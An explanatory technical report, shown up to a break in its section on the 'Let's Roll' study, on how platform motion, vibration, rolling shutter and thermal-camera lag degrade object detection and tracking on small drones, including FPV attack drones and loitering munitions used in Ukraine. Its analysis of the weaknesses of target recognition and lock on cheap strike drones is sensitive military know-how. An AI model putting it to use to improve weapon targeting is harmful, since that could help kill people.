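# Platform motion, vibration and blur as a hazard for machine recognition on small drones

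## Recognition from small drones and the imagery it is trained on

Machine recognition on small drones is the use of software to find, identify or follow objects in video from the drone's own camera. Surveyors, farmers and rescue teams use it, and armies now fit it to weapons cheap enough to use only once. Nearly all of it relies on a neural network, a program that engineers train on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules by hand. Its accuracy in flight therefore depends on how closely the footage resembles those pictures. Small drones shake, turn sharply and sometimes dive, and these movements show in the footage. Recognition can get worse as a result, even when the video looks much the same to the operator.

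### The aircraft and their cameras

In this report, a small uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board and is light enough for one or two people to carry. A person on the ground or an onboard computer flies it. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a fast, cheap version, usually a quadcopter, whose pilot steers by live video from a camera in the nose. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts Ukraine's output for 2024 at more than 1.5 million FPV drones. The same frame can serve as a scout, a bomber, a radio relay or a one-way attack drone, depending on what the crew attaches to it.

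*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines a loitering munition roughly as an expendable aircraft with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area, find a target with its sensors and crash into it. Unlike most missiles, it can be launched before anyone knows exactly where or when it will strike. The older ones are large (the Israeli Harpy weighs about 130 kg), but many newer ones weigh around 10 kg, and the Turkish Kargu-2 weighs 7 kg. An FPV drone carrying explosives does much the same thing at the end of its flight.

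Most loitering munitions carry a daylight video camera and an infrared one, according to Bode and Watts. Some anti-radar types, such as the Harpy, home in on radio emissions and carry no camera, so image blur does not affect them. Builders of FPV drones usually bolt the camera straight to the frame, fit a wide-angle lens so the pilot can see where the aircraft is going, and use a rolling-shutter sensor, which records each row of the image at a slightly different moment. More expensive aircraft, including the DJI Mavic camera drones common on both sides in Ukraine, hang the camera in a gimbal, a motorized mount that turns it to counter the aircraft's rotation.

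The wide lens leaves few pixels on a distant target. In an image 1,280 pixels across, taken through a lens that covers 100 degrees, a six-metre vehicle seen side-on from 500 metres is about six pixels long. CSIS reports that the range of target recognition in Ukraine has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in ordinary combat conditions, which presumably takes a narrower lens or a finer sensor than this. Budgets are tight, though, with one Ukrainian firm's add-on vision module for FPV drones priced at roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

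### Detecting, classifying and holding a lock

CSIS divides automatic target recognition into detecting an object of interest, classifying it as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and tracking it as it moves. In current software, a single network called a detector usually does both the detecting and the classifying. It marks objects in a single image with boxes, class names and confidence scores. A tracker is software that follows one chosen object from frame to frame. The system has a target lock when a tracker follows an object that an operator or a detector has chosen and steers the aircraft towards it.

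Tracking software can lock onto a target without identifying it. The simplest trackers take a patch of pixels and search the next frame for the closest match. The Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera, which seems fair. These trackers can lose a truck when it drives into shadow or behind a line of trees, because the patch of pixels changes. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the $70 module, tries to avoid this by having the software recognise the vehicle itself, so that the lock holds when the vehicle's appearance changes.

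Detectors and trackers also fail differently. A detector that misses a car in one blurred frame may detect it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, but a tracker that slips from the car onto a bush will keep following the bush, and the aircraft will follow it too.

### What fielded systems are known to do

Holding a lock on an object chosen by a person is the best-documented of these jobs. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watches a test of the Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already fly. The pilot selects an old car moving along a dirt road, a red flash on the monitor confirms the lock, the pilot lets go of the stick, and the drone flies itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for about the last 500 metres. This single flight at the maker's own test site shows that the function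 exists, but it is very little evidence of how often it works. The evidence for that comes mostly from the company, whose founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results.

The function has spread quickly. CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine's first purchases of 2024, compared with nearly two million drones of all kinds built that year. The Kyiv Independent now calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, largely as self-guidance over this last stretch of flight.

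Bode and Watts give the broadest view of loitering munitions, in a catalogue of 24 models from makers in ten countries, compiled from brochures, press releases, defence ministries and news reports. All 24 appear to have some automated navigation. Makers also widely advertise automated tracking of a target the operator has designated. AeroVironment markets its Switchblade as able to follow a moving target without further steering, and WB Group's Warmate has an attack mode based on onboard video tracking. Recognition is rarer, though makers or reporters describe some target or object recognition software for at least eight of the 24. One of those, the South Korean Devil Killer, seems never to have reached serial production.

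Bode and Watts stress that these are counts of claims. The Kargu-2 shows how unreliable such claims can be. Its maker, STM, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" until a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that the weapon might have attacked people in Libya without a data link to an operator. STM's later material limits the autonomy to navigation. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed only the wording, not the weapon.

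The recognition software also makes only fairly coarse distinctions. According to NPR, the Lupynis can distinguish vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems can distinguish a tank from a person, but that telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". CSIS found that deployed systems were limited to basic recognition and tracking, and that people decided whether to engage.

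More recently, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator, using computers as cheap as a Raspberry Pi. Kryzhanivska is relaying an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the research firm Molfar, and does not say whether the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. If the designs work as described, no operator can catch the detector's mistakes before a strike, so its accuracy on bad footage matters more than it does for a pilot-selected lock.

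### How accuracy is scored

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. They divide the area where the two boxes overlap by the area they cover together. If the true box is 40 pixels by 20 and the detector's box is the same size but 4 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 720 square pixels, the combined area is 880, and the ratio is 0.82. For a vehicle that measures only 10 pixels by 5, the same 4-pixel error gives a ratio of 0.43. A common rule counts a box as correct at 0.5 or more, so an error that hardly matters on a near vehicle causes a distant one to be scored as a miss.

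Two further numbers depend on the operating threshold, the confidence score above which a fielded system reports a detection. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are right. Suppose a test set contains four vehicles and the detector produces five boxes:

| Box | Confidence | On a real vehicle? | Confidence if every score halves |
|---|---|---|---|
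| A | 0.90 | yes | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | yes | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | no | 0.30 |
| D | 0.50 | yes | 0.25 |
| E | 0.30 | no | 0.15 |

With the threshold at 0.55, the system reports boxes A, B and C. Two of the three are correct (precision 0.67), and it detects two of the four vehicles (recall 0.50). Lowering the threshold to 0.45 adds box D, which raises both figures to 0.75.

Researchers usually use mean average precision (mAP) when they want a single number that does not depend on a choice of score threshold. They go down the list from the highest score and note the precision each time a real vehicle is detected: 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B and 3/4 at D. The fourth vehicle is never detected, so it contributes zero, and the average over all four is 0.69. Averaging this result over every class of object gives the mAP. mAP50 uses the 0.5 overlap rule, while a stricter version averages over ten overlap rules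 from 0.5 to 0.95.

The last column of the table shows why mAP can mislead anyone judging a fielded system. If poor images halve every confidence score, the order of the boxes stays the same and so does the mAP, at 0.69. But a system with its threshold at 0.55 now reports nothing, so its recall falls from 0.50 to zero. Real degradation is messier and usually lowers mAP too. Still, recall at the threshold in use is a much better guide than a published mAP to what an operator will see on the screen.

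### What the models learn from

Most developers take a network already trained on a large public image collection and adjust it with their own pictures. The Kyiv Independent names YOLOv8, a free detector, as an example of the open-source software behind much of Ukraine's visual AI. The standard downloadable versions of YOLOv8 were trained on COCO, a collection that Lin and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). COCO holds about 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, largely from Flickr, and detectors are normally trained on 80 of its object classes. These include people, cars, buses and trucks, mostly photographed from ground level.

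Two public datasets supply aerial imagery for training. VisDrone, from a team at Tianjin University, contains 288 video clips and 10,209 still images of streets, crowds and traffic in Chinese cities. UAVDT, which Du and colleagues published in *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (2018), contains about 80,000 frames of road traffic selected from ten hours of video. The VisDrone team flew DJI Mavic and Phantom drones, and the UAVDT team flew a DJI Inspire 2. These are camera drones with gimbals, flown to get good pictures, and they differ greatly from an FPV drone, whose camera is bolted on.

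These collections do contain some blur. People upload blurred photographs, and a gimbal doesn't prevent the blur from a car speeding past. Some of UAVDT's tracking sequences are flagged for "object blur" and "camera rotation", and VisDrone's tracking clips carry flags for camera motion and fast motion. But none of these labels measures the amount of blur. COCO has no blur label. VisDrone's detection labels record whether an object is hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, but not whether it is blurred. UAVDT's blur flag covers a whole sequence and gives neither the length of the blur in pixels nor the number of blurred frames. A high score on any of these sets is therefore an average over an unknown mixture of sharp and blurred images, probably mostly sharp, and doesn't show how well the detector does on the blurred ones.

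Military collections may be closer to the real conditions. The Lupynis's network learned from hours of combat footage, according to NPR, and some of that must have come from shaking aircraft. Bondar says Ukraine's accumulated footage came from "mostly analog, cheap cameras", which makes fine distinctions harder but resembles what a cheap drone will record. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a large labelled set from which a manufacturer can request footage that matches its own drone in altitude, camera type or resolution. According to CSIS, the labelling rules cover resolution, season and metadata, among other things. The separate set for checking models shows a given tank with different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone netting. These examples vary the tank or its surroundings, and CSIS does not mention whether the ministry also varies how the camera moves.

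### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A network learns which patterns of pixels went with which labels in its training examples. Its test score measures how well it performs on similar images and does not guarantee any level of performance on different ones. The network will still produce boxes and confidence figures for unfamiliar images, because it has no built-in way to flag them.

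In 2022 the Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads to follow Russian columns. Then the Russian army left the north, the columns stopped, and the new footage came from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. CSIS reports that the road-camera models became less useful. The team and outside developers began building several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, such as that from one type of drone.

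A shift can also occur during a flight. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which a cheap attack drone was meant to find a parked car by matching its camera's view against pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft. Light rain blurred the camera shortly after launch, and although the software and the target had not changed, the drone wandered off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

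Aircraft movement can impair recognition even in clear weather. It does so in four ways, all of which can result from a single hard turn: blur within a single exposure, row-by-row distortion from a rolling shutter, jitter (the small, fast changes in where the camera points that remain after any stabilization), and large movement of the scene between frames.

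## Blur during the exposure

A camera gathers light for a short time to make each image, and anything that moves across the sensor during this exposure leaves a smear. In *Pixel-Wise Motion Deblurring of Thermal Videos*, Manikandasriram, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat each pixel of an ordinary camera as recording the average of the light that reaches it during the exposure. All of that light comes from one point in the scene while the camera is still, but when the camera moves, a pixel at the edge of a truck may collect light from the truck for half the exposure and from the road for the other half, so its brightness matches neither.

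The blur kernel is the path, in pixels, that a single point of the scene traces across the image during the exposure. Over a short exposure the path is usually close to a straight line, so a length and a direction describe it well enough. For this reason, Sieberth, Wackrow and Chandler, who work on measuring and mapping from drone photographs, expect more complicated paths to be rare on drones (*UAV Image Blur*, 2015).

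### Flight and rotation

A camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree view has a focal length of 640 pixels, which is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. The rest of the arithmetic uses this number to convert angles into pixels.

When the drone flies sideways to its line of sight, or flies level with the camera looking straight down:

blur length = speed × exposure time ÷ ground distance per pixel

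From 50 metres up, each pixel covers 50/640 of a metre of ground, or about 8 centimetres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 20 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears the image by about 2.6 pixels. *Automatic Isolation of Blurred Images from UAV Image Sequences* (Sieberth, Wackrow and Chandler, 2013) applies the same relation to a camera with finer pixels and gives 4 pixels of blur at 11 metres a second, 100 metres up, with the same exposure time. Flying straight at an object enlarges its image instead of sliding it sideways, an effect that matters mostly in a terminal dive.

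Map-makers often rearrange the formula to find the longest acceptable exposure. A guide from NTNU, a Norwegian university, limits the exposure to the time the drone takes to cross the ground covered by one pixel. Its writer planned to photograph a river delta in Svalbard in weak October light, at 30 kilometres an hour and 2 centimetres per pixel. The limit was 1/500 of a second, but the camera needed a longer exposure, between 1/400 and 1/320. The writer got sharp pictures by slowing the drone to 18 kilometres an hour, but the pilot of an attack drone usually can't slow down.

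For rotation the formula is:

blur length = angular rate × exposure time × focal length in pixels

The angular rate is in radians per second, so 100 degrees per second is 1.75. A drone turning at that rate smears the example image by about 11 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure and 1.1 pixels in a 1-millisecond exposure. Distance does not appear in this formula, so climbing reduces the blur from flight but not the blur from turning. The camera model in *Gyroscope-Aided Motion Deblurring with Deep Networks* (2018) likewise divides the camera's change of position, but not its rotation, by the depth of the scene.

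The 11-pixel figure applies near the centre of the image. Through an undistorted 90-degree lens, the same turn moves the left and right edges twice as fast as the middle, so the smear there reaches 22 pixels. Rolling about the camera's optical axis at the same rate leaves the centre sharp and smears everything else along arcs, by 11 pixels at the left and right edges. A real manoeuvre mixes these motions. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026) notes that the blur kernel in farm drone images varies across the frame, so a weed at the edge smears along a different path from a crop row in the middle.

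In the example, flight and rotation blur the image equally when the drone turns at 23 degrees a second, and at any faster rate rotation causes more of the blur. Flight causes more blur closer to the ground. At 5 metres up, the drone would have to turn at about 230 degrees a second for rotation to match it.

Most of the literature ranks rotation as the largest source of motion blur. *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) calls it the typical main cause, and Sieberth and colleagues found that turns and turbulence blurred drone images more than forward flight did. Ramirez, Renshaw and colleagues are a partial exception. In *Motion blur modeling for multi-rotor and fixed wing UAVs* (2023), they say rotational blur ranges from overwhelming to trivial and that designers can usually mitigate it, which leaves speed, altitude, pixel size and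 exposure time as the deciding factors. That seems right for a survey drone with a gimbal on a straight course. An FPV drone's camera is fixed to the frame and turns with it, so rotation is probably the main cause of blur there.

### Vibration

The motors and propellers shake the airframe, and wind, turbulence and sudden stick movements add slower motion. In an analysis in *INSANE* (2022), a collection of drone flights with detailed sensor records, the main vibration frequency rises and falls with motor speed. Damaged propellers increase the vibration. In accelerometer tests in *Sensors and Instrumentation, Aircraft/Aerospace, Energy Harvesting & Dynamic Environments Testing, Volume 7*, damage had a bigger effect on standard propellers than on low-noise ones.

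Almost all of the resulting blur comes from vibration that tilts the camera. Shaking the camera sideways by a millimetre shifts its view of the ground by a millimetre, which from 50 metres up is about an eightieth of a pixel. Tilting it by a tenth of a degree at the same height shifts the view by 1.1 pixels. Miraliakbari, Hahn and Engels (2012), in *Vibrations of a Gyrocopter*, measured both kinds of motion on a small crewed aircraft and found the sideways shaking harmless, but not the rotation. A tenth of their readings of rotation about the axis of flight exceeded 0.1 radians a second. At that rate, an 8-millisecond exposure from 500 metres up smears the ground by about 40 centimetres, or two to four of their pixels, which each covered 10 to 20 centimetres.

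How much a vibration blurs the image depends on whether the exposure is longer or shorter than one full cycle of the vibration. *Mitigating effects of telescope jitter through differentiable forward-modeling* (Charles, Desdoigts and colleagues, 2026) places the dividing line at a frequency of one over the exposure time, which is 100 hertz for a 10-millisecond exposure and 1,000 hertz for a 1-millisecond exposure. The paper is about a space telescope, but the geometry is the same for a drone camera.

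Suppose the example camera rocks by a tenth of a degree to each side, 180 times a second. (The frequency is a measured one for a small quadcopter, while the angle is only for illustration.) The picture then swings 1.1 pixels each way, and one full swing takes 5.6 milliseconds:

- A 10-millisecond exposure covers nearly two full swings, so the smear is 2.2 pixels long, the whole width of the movement. A 20-millisecond exposure would give the same 2.2 pixels, though it would double the blur from a turn.
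- A 1-millisecond exposure covers less than a fifth of a swing, and the smear depends on when it happens. In mid-swing the camera is rotating at 113 degrees a second and the smear reaches 1.2 pixels. At the end of a swing, where the camera stops and reverses, it is under 0.2 pixels.

In the long exposure, the smear is also uneven. Boreman (2001), in a textbook on optical systems, explains that a vibrating point spends most of its time near the two ends of its path, where it slows and reverses. A bright dot therefore appears as a faint line with a bright spot at each end. For the short exposure, *Image resolution limits resulting from mechanical vibrations. Part III* treats blur from slow vibration as random from one exposure to the next, with no single formula to describe it. A video from a shaking drone can therefore contain fairly sharp frames among the blurred ones.

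### What has been measured on real drones

ArduPilot is a widely used open-source autopilot, and its guide *Measuring Vibration with IMU Batch Sampler* shows a strong vibration peak at 180 hertz in the flight log of a hovering quadcopter with 5-inch propellers. It puts the usual motor peak at around 200 hertz on smaller multicopters and around 100 hertz on larger ones, with weaker peaks at multiples of those frequencies. On a model with 3-inch propellers, the motors might reach 600 hertz at full throttle. Across this range, a 10-millisecond exposure covers one to six cycles, and a 1-millisecond exposure covers a tenth to six tenths of one. Depending on the light, an exposure on a small drone can therefore last for several vibration cycles or only a fraction of one.

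Those readings come from the flight controller, and the camera may shake differently. Lamaka, Katkovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Damping Suspension Performance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Camera Equipment*, put a gyroscope in the same housing as a camera and fixed the housing rigidly to a DJI Matrice 300, a large commercial quadcopter. They flew the drone at 150 metres, at four speeds from 1.5 to 7 metres a second. The strongest vibration was near 45 hertz at the two lower speeds and near 55 hertz at the two higher ones. Motion below 15 hertz grew with flight speed, which they attribute partly to wind.

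Lamaka and colleagues put the slow motion at about a tenth of their gyroscope's 0.6-degree drift, or roughly 0.06 degrees. In the example camera that is two thirds of a pixel, and a 10-millisecond exposure would capture only part of it. This suggests that slow motion causes little blur on a heavy drone flown gently, but it is weak evidence about a light one flown hard. The gyroscope also took only 170 readings a second, so it could not properly measure vibration above 85 hertz, which could have appeared in the data at a false, lower frequency.

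A chapter titled *Optical Transfer Functions for Image Motion and Vibration* gives a typical angular rate of about 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) a second for an unstabilized airborne camera on vibration isolators. At that rate, the example camera's image would smear by only 0.4 pixels in 10 milliseconds, but with a lens of ten times the focal length it would smear by nearly 4 pixels.

Measurements of blur in actual drone photographs are rarer. Sieberth and colleagues (2013) bolted a camera to a shaking table used for earthquake tests, took nearly 2,000 pictures with known movement, and used them to develop software that estimates blur from the image alone. For the worst picture in a set of real drone photographs, the software gave an estimate equivalent to 95 pixels of blur. This figure is rough because they had not yet worked out how the software's estimates related to real camera movement,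 but it is far more than the 4 pixels they calculated for level flight. Turns or gusts are the likely cause.

### What blur removes from an image

Optical engineers describe the loss of contrast with the modulation transfer function (MTF). For a photograph of evenly spaced light and dark stripes, the MTF gives the share of the original contrast that remains at each stripe spacing. A value of 1 means the stripes keep their full contrast, and 0 means they have merged into uniform grey.

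Pittelkau and McKinley (2016), in *Optical transfer functions, weighting functions, and metrics for images*, divide the camera's movement during an exposure into displacement, smear and jitter. Displacement is the average shift, which moves the picture without blurring it. Smear is the steady drift in one direction, and jitter is whatever movement remains. Each has its own transfer function, and multiplying them gives the total effect of the motion. For stripes at right angles to the movement, with a spacing of p pixels from one light stripe to the next, the standard results are:

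- Straight smear of length b: sin(πb/p) ÷ (πb/p), known as a sinc function.
- Vibration over whole cycles, with a swing of D pixels to each side: J₀(2πD/p), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a ripple that fades slowly.
- Random jitter with a standard deviation of s pixels: exp(−2(πs/p)²), a Gaussian or bell curve.

The table applies these to the 11-pixel smear from the turning drone, a vibration of 11 pixels from end to end, and random jitter with the same standard deviation as the smear (3.2 pixels). A minus sign means that light and dark have changed places.

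| Stripe spacing | Straight smear | Vibration | Random jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 pixels | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 22 pixels | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 11 pixels | 0 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| 7.3 pixels | −0.21 | −0.27 | 0.02 |

A straight smear of 11 pixels reduces the contrast of stripes 11 pixels apart to zero, because every pixel collects light from exactly one light stripe and one dark stripe, so they all end up the same grey. Finer stripes partly reappear at some spacings, but with no more than about a fifth of their contrast, and at 7.3 pixels light and dark are reversed. Detail finer than about 11 pixels is therefore effectively lost for recognition. Vibration of the same total width reduces contrast slightly more at coarse spacings, because each image point spends more time near the two ends of its path.

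Motion blur removes detail only along the direction of movement. Even very fine stripes remain visible if they run parallel to the smear, because each pixel moves along a single stripe and keeps its brightness. On a truck seen from the side, horizontal blur smears the window posts, the wheels and the gap behind the cab, but leaves the roofline and the bottom edge sharp.

Real vibration mixes many frequencies, and engineers often model all the resulting blur as Gaussian. Vollmerhausen, Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling the blur associated with vibration and motion*, judge this reasonably accurate in most cases. But they say the common practice of leaving out motion blur altogether causes substantial errors in models of how people search for targets.

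In *UAV Image Blur*, Sieberth and colleagues used the shaking table again to test how blur affects feature points, the small distinctive patches that mapping programs match between photographs. The software found 12,214 points in a sharp image. When the camera moved 0.38 millimetres during the exposure, the software still found 72% as many, but it matched only 17% of those to the right place in the sharp image. At 1.03 millimetres, it found 22% as many and matched under 2% of them correctly.

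The size of this blur in pixels is uncertain. In the team's 2013 set-up one pixel covered about 0.43 millimetres, and if that held here, the worst image had only about 2.4 pixels of blur. But the same paper says that 2 pixels is too little to affect detection or matching, which doesn't fit well with those counts. The percentages are also for feature points, so they don't carry over to a neural network detector. The team found it difficult to judge the amount of blur by eye, and pictures that looked good could still cause problems. Those findings probably do carry over.

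### Blur compared with the size of the target

The effect of blur on recognition depends on how large the target is in the image. Target-relative blur is the blur length divided by the target's size in the image. For a vehicle 200 pixels long, 11 pixels of blur gives a value of 0.055, and the wheels, windows and outline are still visible. For a vehicle 15 pixels long, the same blur gives 0.73. The wheels of that vehicle would be only two or three pixels wide even without blur, and the vehicle becomes a streak 26 pixels long with full contrast only in the middle 4 pixels. If the detector still recognises a vehicle, a box drawn around the streak would overlap the true box by a ratio of 0.58, just above the usual 0.5 minimum for a correct detection.

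A vertical smear would be worse. The same vehicle is only about 5 pixels high, so its contrast would drop by more than half. Sieberth and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to sharpen blurred images, and had to treat targets smaller than the blur as special cases.

In the example camera, a six-metre vehicle is 200 pixels long at 19 metres and 15 pixels long at about 250 metres. A longer lens would make it larger, but would lengthen the smear by the same factor, so the target-relative blur would stay the same. With the lens cancelled out, the two formulas become:

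- From sideways flight: speed × exposure time ÷ target length.
- From rotation: angular rate × exposure time × distance ÷ target length.

During a 10-millisecond exposure, flying at 20 metres a second blurs the six-metre vehicle by 3% of its length at any distance. Turning at 100 degrees a second blurs it by 15% at 50 metres and by 145% at 500 metres. I think the best reason to worry about rotation more than speed is that rotation does the most harm to distant targets, which cover the fewest pixels. Zooming in does not reduce the blur as a share of the vehicle's length, but turning more slowly or shortening the exposure does. A shorter exposure also makes the image noisier.

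### Uncooled thermal cameras

Most thermal cameras cannot reduce blur with a shorter exposure because their sensors are always exposed. Affordable ones use an uncooled sensor called a microbolometer, in which infrared radiation warms each pixel and the circuit measures the change in its electrical resistance. As Manikandasriram and colleagues explain, pixels take time to warm and cool, and nothing resets them between frames. Each reading therefore includes some heat from earlier parts of the scene, with a weight that decays exponentially. After a sudden change, a pixel completes about 63% of the change in one time constant and needs about five time constants to come within 1% of its new value.

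The result is a tail behind a moving object instead of an even smear. With a fairly typical time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the same focal length and turning rate as before, the tail fades to 37% of its starting strength after 11 pixels and is below 1% after about 56. Coarse detail loses more contrast than it does in an ordinary camera with a 10-millisecond exposure. Stripes 44 pixels apart keep 53% of their contrast, compared with 90% in the ordinary camera.

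Small targets also look cooler than they are. A hot object 8 pixels wide covers each pixel for only about 7 milliseconds, so the pixel gets about halfway to the right reading. An object 200 pixels wide covers each pixel long enough for the pixel to reach the right reading.

More expensive thermal cameras avoid this lag by detecting infrared light directly, much as an ordinary camera detects visible light, so they can use a short exposure and a global shutter. But according to Manikandasriram and colleagues, their sensors must be cooled to 77 kelvin (about −196 °C), and their price restricts them to high-end uses. A cheap drone with a thermal camera will almost certainly carry the uncooled kind, which has the lag and lacks a global shutter.

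## Rolling shutter and vibration

Most cheap daylight cameras lack a global shutter too. Their sensors record the image one row at a time, usually from top to bottom. If the camera moves while the rows are being recorded, each row shows the scene from a slightly different direction, which can distort shapes even in a sharp image.

The size of the distortion depends on the readout time, the delay between the first row and the last. In *Photogrammetric Accuracy and Modeling of Rolling Shutter Cameras*, Vautherin, Rutishauser and colleagues (2016) put it at 30 to 40 milliseconds for most consumer cameras and estimated 74 milliseconds for the DJI Phantom 2 Vision+, a popular camera drone. Some small cameras are faster. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces a test result of 15.8 milliseconds for the RunCam 5, an action camera. The examples below assume 20 milliseconds and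 an image 720 rows high, with the same 640-pixel focal length as before.

### Slanting, stretching and squashing

Suppose the drone turns steadily to the right past a lamp post. The scene slides to the left across the sensor. The sensor records the top of the post first. By the time it reaches the middle row, 10 milliseconds later, the post has moved 11 pixels to the left, and by the last row it has moved 22. Each row is correct for its own moment, but together they show a post that leans to the right. The formula is the one for rotational blur, with the readout time in place of the exposure time:

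shift between first and last row = angular rate × readout time × focal length in pixels

Rotating at 100 degrees a second shifts the image 22 pixels over 720 rows, a lean of about 1.8 degrees. Sideways flight also causes a lean, but usually a smaller one. At 20 metres a second and 50 metres up, the shift is about 5 pixels.

A target covers only some of the rows, so it shows only part of the slant. A target 40 rows tall slants by just over one pixel, and one 300 rows tall slants by about nine. With this lens, a vehicle two metres high covers 40 rows at 32 metres and 300 rows at just over 4 metres, so it slants noticeably only at very short range.

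Vertical movement changes an object's height in the image. When the camera tilts upwards, the scene moves down the sensor in the same direction as the readout. The object's lower edge moves further down before the readout reaches it, so the object covers more rows and looks stretched. The example sensor reads 36 rows per millisecond, and a tilt of 100 degrees per second moves the scene by 1.1 rows per millisecond, so a 300-row object comes out about 310 rows tall. Tilting downwards at the same rate squashes it to 291 rows. The two effects are reversed on a sensor that reads from bottom to top.

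In *Geometric Models of Rolling-Shutter Cameras*, Meingast, Geyer and Sastry derive a more general version for a camera that slides or rolls. Each point's position is the one an ordinary camera would record, plus a correction proportional to how fast the image is moving at that point. Rolling about the optical axis bends vertical lines into curves, because the sideways speed changes with height in the image. They suggest that software can ignore the correction while it stays below one pixel. In the example camera, a turn of 4.5 degrees a second shifts the last row by one pixel, but slanting a 40-row target by one pixel takes a turn of 81 degrees a second.

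### Why a short exposure doesn't help

Shortening the exposure reduces the blur in each row but doesn't shorten the delay between rows. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the example turn blurs the image by only 1.1 pixels, but the lamp post still leans by 22 pixels. Meingast and colleagues write that exposure length has "no geometric effects".

However, a global shutter makes a difference only when the exposure is short, because blur from a longer exposure hides the slant, according to *Global shutter vs rolling shutter*, a white paper from the camera maker Axis. During a steady turn, blur exceeds slant when the exposure lasts longer than the sensor takes to read the target's rows. That takes 1.1 milliseconds for a 40-row target and 8.3 milliseconds for a 300-row target. On small targets, slant is therefore the larger effect only in good light, which allows a very short exposure.

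### Vibration and "jello"

A vibrating camera turns back and forth while the sensor reads the rows, so the image shift changes direction down the frame and a straight post looks wavy. The number of waves is the vibration frequency times the readout time. At 150 hertz, three waves fit down the frame, each 240 rows long. If the camera rocks by a tenth of a degree to each side, the post appears up to 1.1 pixels to the left or right of its true position. If the camera rocks up and down instead, bands of the image alternately stretch and shrink.

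Hobbyists call this "jello" because of how it looks in video. If the camera vibrated at exactly 150 hertz and recorded 30 frames a second, it would complete five swings per frame, and the waves would stay on the same rows. Motors don't run that steadily, so the waves drift up or down between frames and the scene quivers. Baker, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Removing Rolling Shutter Wobble*, note that the effect is often almost invisible in a single image even when the video wobbles dramatically. A detector that processes one image at a time may therefore perform better than the video suggests.

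A 40-row target covers only a sixth of a wave, so it shifts sideways by up to 1.1 pixels and leans by up to about the same amount, rather than looking wavy. The shift and the lean change from frame to frame.

With a short exposure, rows captured in mid-swing also smear more than rows captured at the end of a swing, so the sharpness varies down the frame. This may explain the blur reported in *A Grassroots Remote Sensing Toolkit* (2016), which used phones fixed to drones without any damping. Most of the pictures had stripes of blur and slight distortion, which always followed the pixel rows and not the direction of flight. A small vehicle in such a picture may be sharp or blurred depending on which rows it falls on.

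Goudeseune (2013), in *Stitched Panoramas from Toy Airborne Video Cameras*, recommends slower turns and propellers balanced with flecks of adhesive tape. Both are sensible for a hobbyist, but a crew flying an attack drone can follow only the advice about propellers.

### Position estimates and recognition

Rolling shutter clearly harms software that works out positions. In the example turn, the camera rotates 2 degrees between the first row and the last, so a program that treats all the rows as captured at once can misjudge the direction to an object by up to 2 degrees.

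Vautherin and colleagues tested how rolling shutters affect the accuracy of maps. They photographed a site from three consumer drones with rolling shutters and one survey drone with a global shutter, then compared the maps with surveyed points on the ground. At 8 metres a second, the map from one of the consumer drones, the Phantom, was wrong by 13.5 and 17.9 centimetres along the two horizontal axes. Correcting for the drone's movement during readout reduced the errors to 2.3 and 3.7 centimetres. At 1 metre a second, the same correction made little difference.

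Mo, Islam and Sattar (2020), in *IMU-Assisted Learning of Single-View Rolling Shutter Correction*, found a similar effect on visual odometry, which estimates a camera's path from its own video. The average path error was 27 centimetres on uncorrected indoor footage and under 5 centimetres on global-shutter images reconstructed for the same camera.

Slant matters less for a detector, because its box only has to be roughly right. If a target 300 pixels square is slanted by nine pixels, its box widens to 309 pixels and still overlaps the original by a ratio of 0.97. A lean of 1.8 degrees is also small compared with a quadcopter's bank angle in ordinary flight.

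*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that found the gates on a course using one rolling-shutter camera and a neural network. It reached 100 kilometres an hour and won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi against other AI teams and three human world champions. However, the team knew what the gates looked like, and the result doesn't show whether a global shutter would have worked better.

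### The "Let's Roll" comparison

*Let's Roll* (Hu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two shutters directly, but in simulation. The team used Unreal Engine 5, a program for making video games, to render pedestrians in 40 street scenes at five times of day. Five cameras filmed each scene at 32,400 frames a second. The first of every 1,080 frames served as the global-shutter image. The team built the rolling-shutter image by taking each successive row from the next frame, which imitates a 33-millisecond readout.

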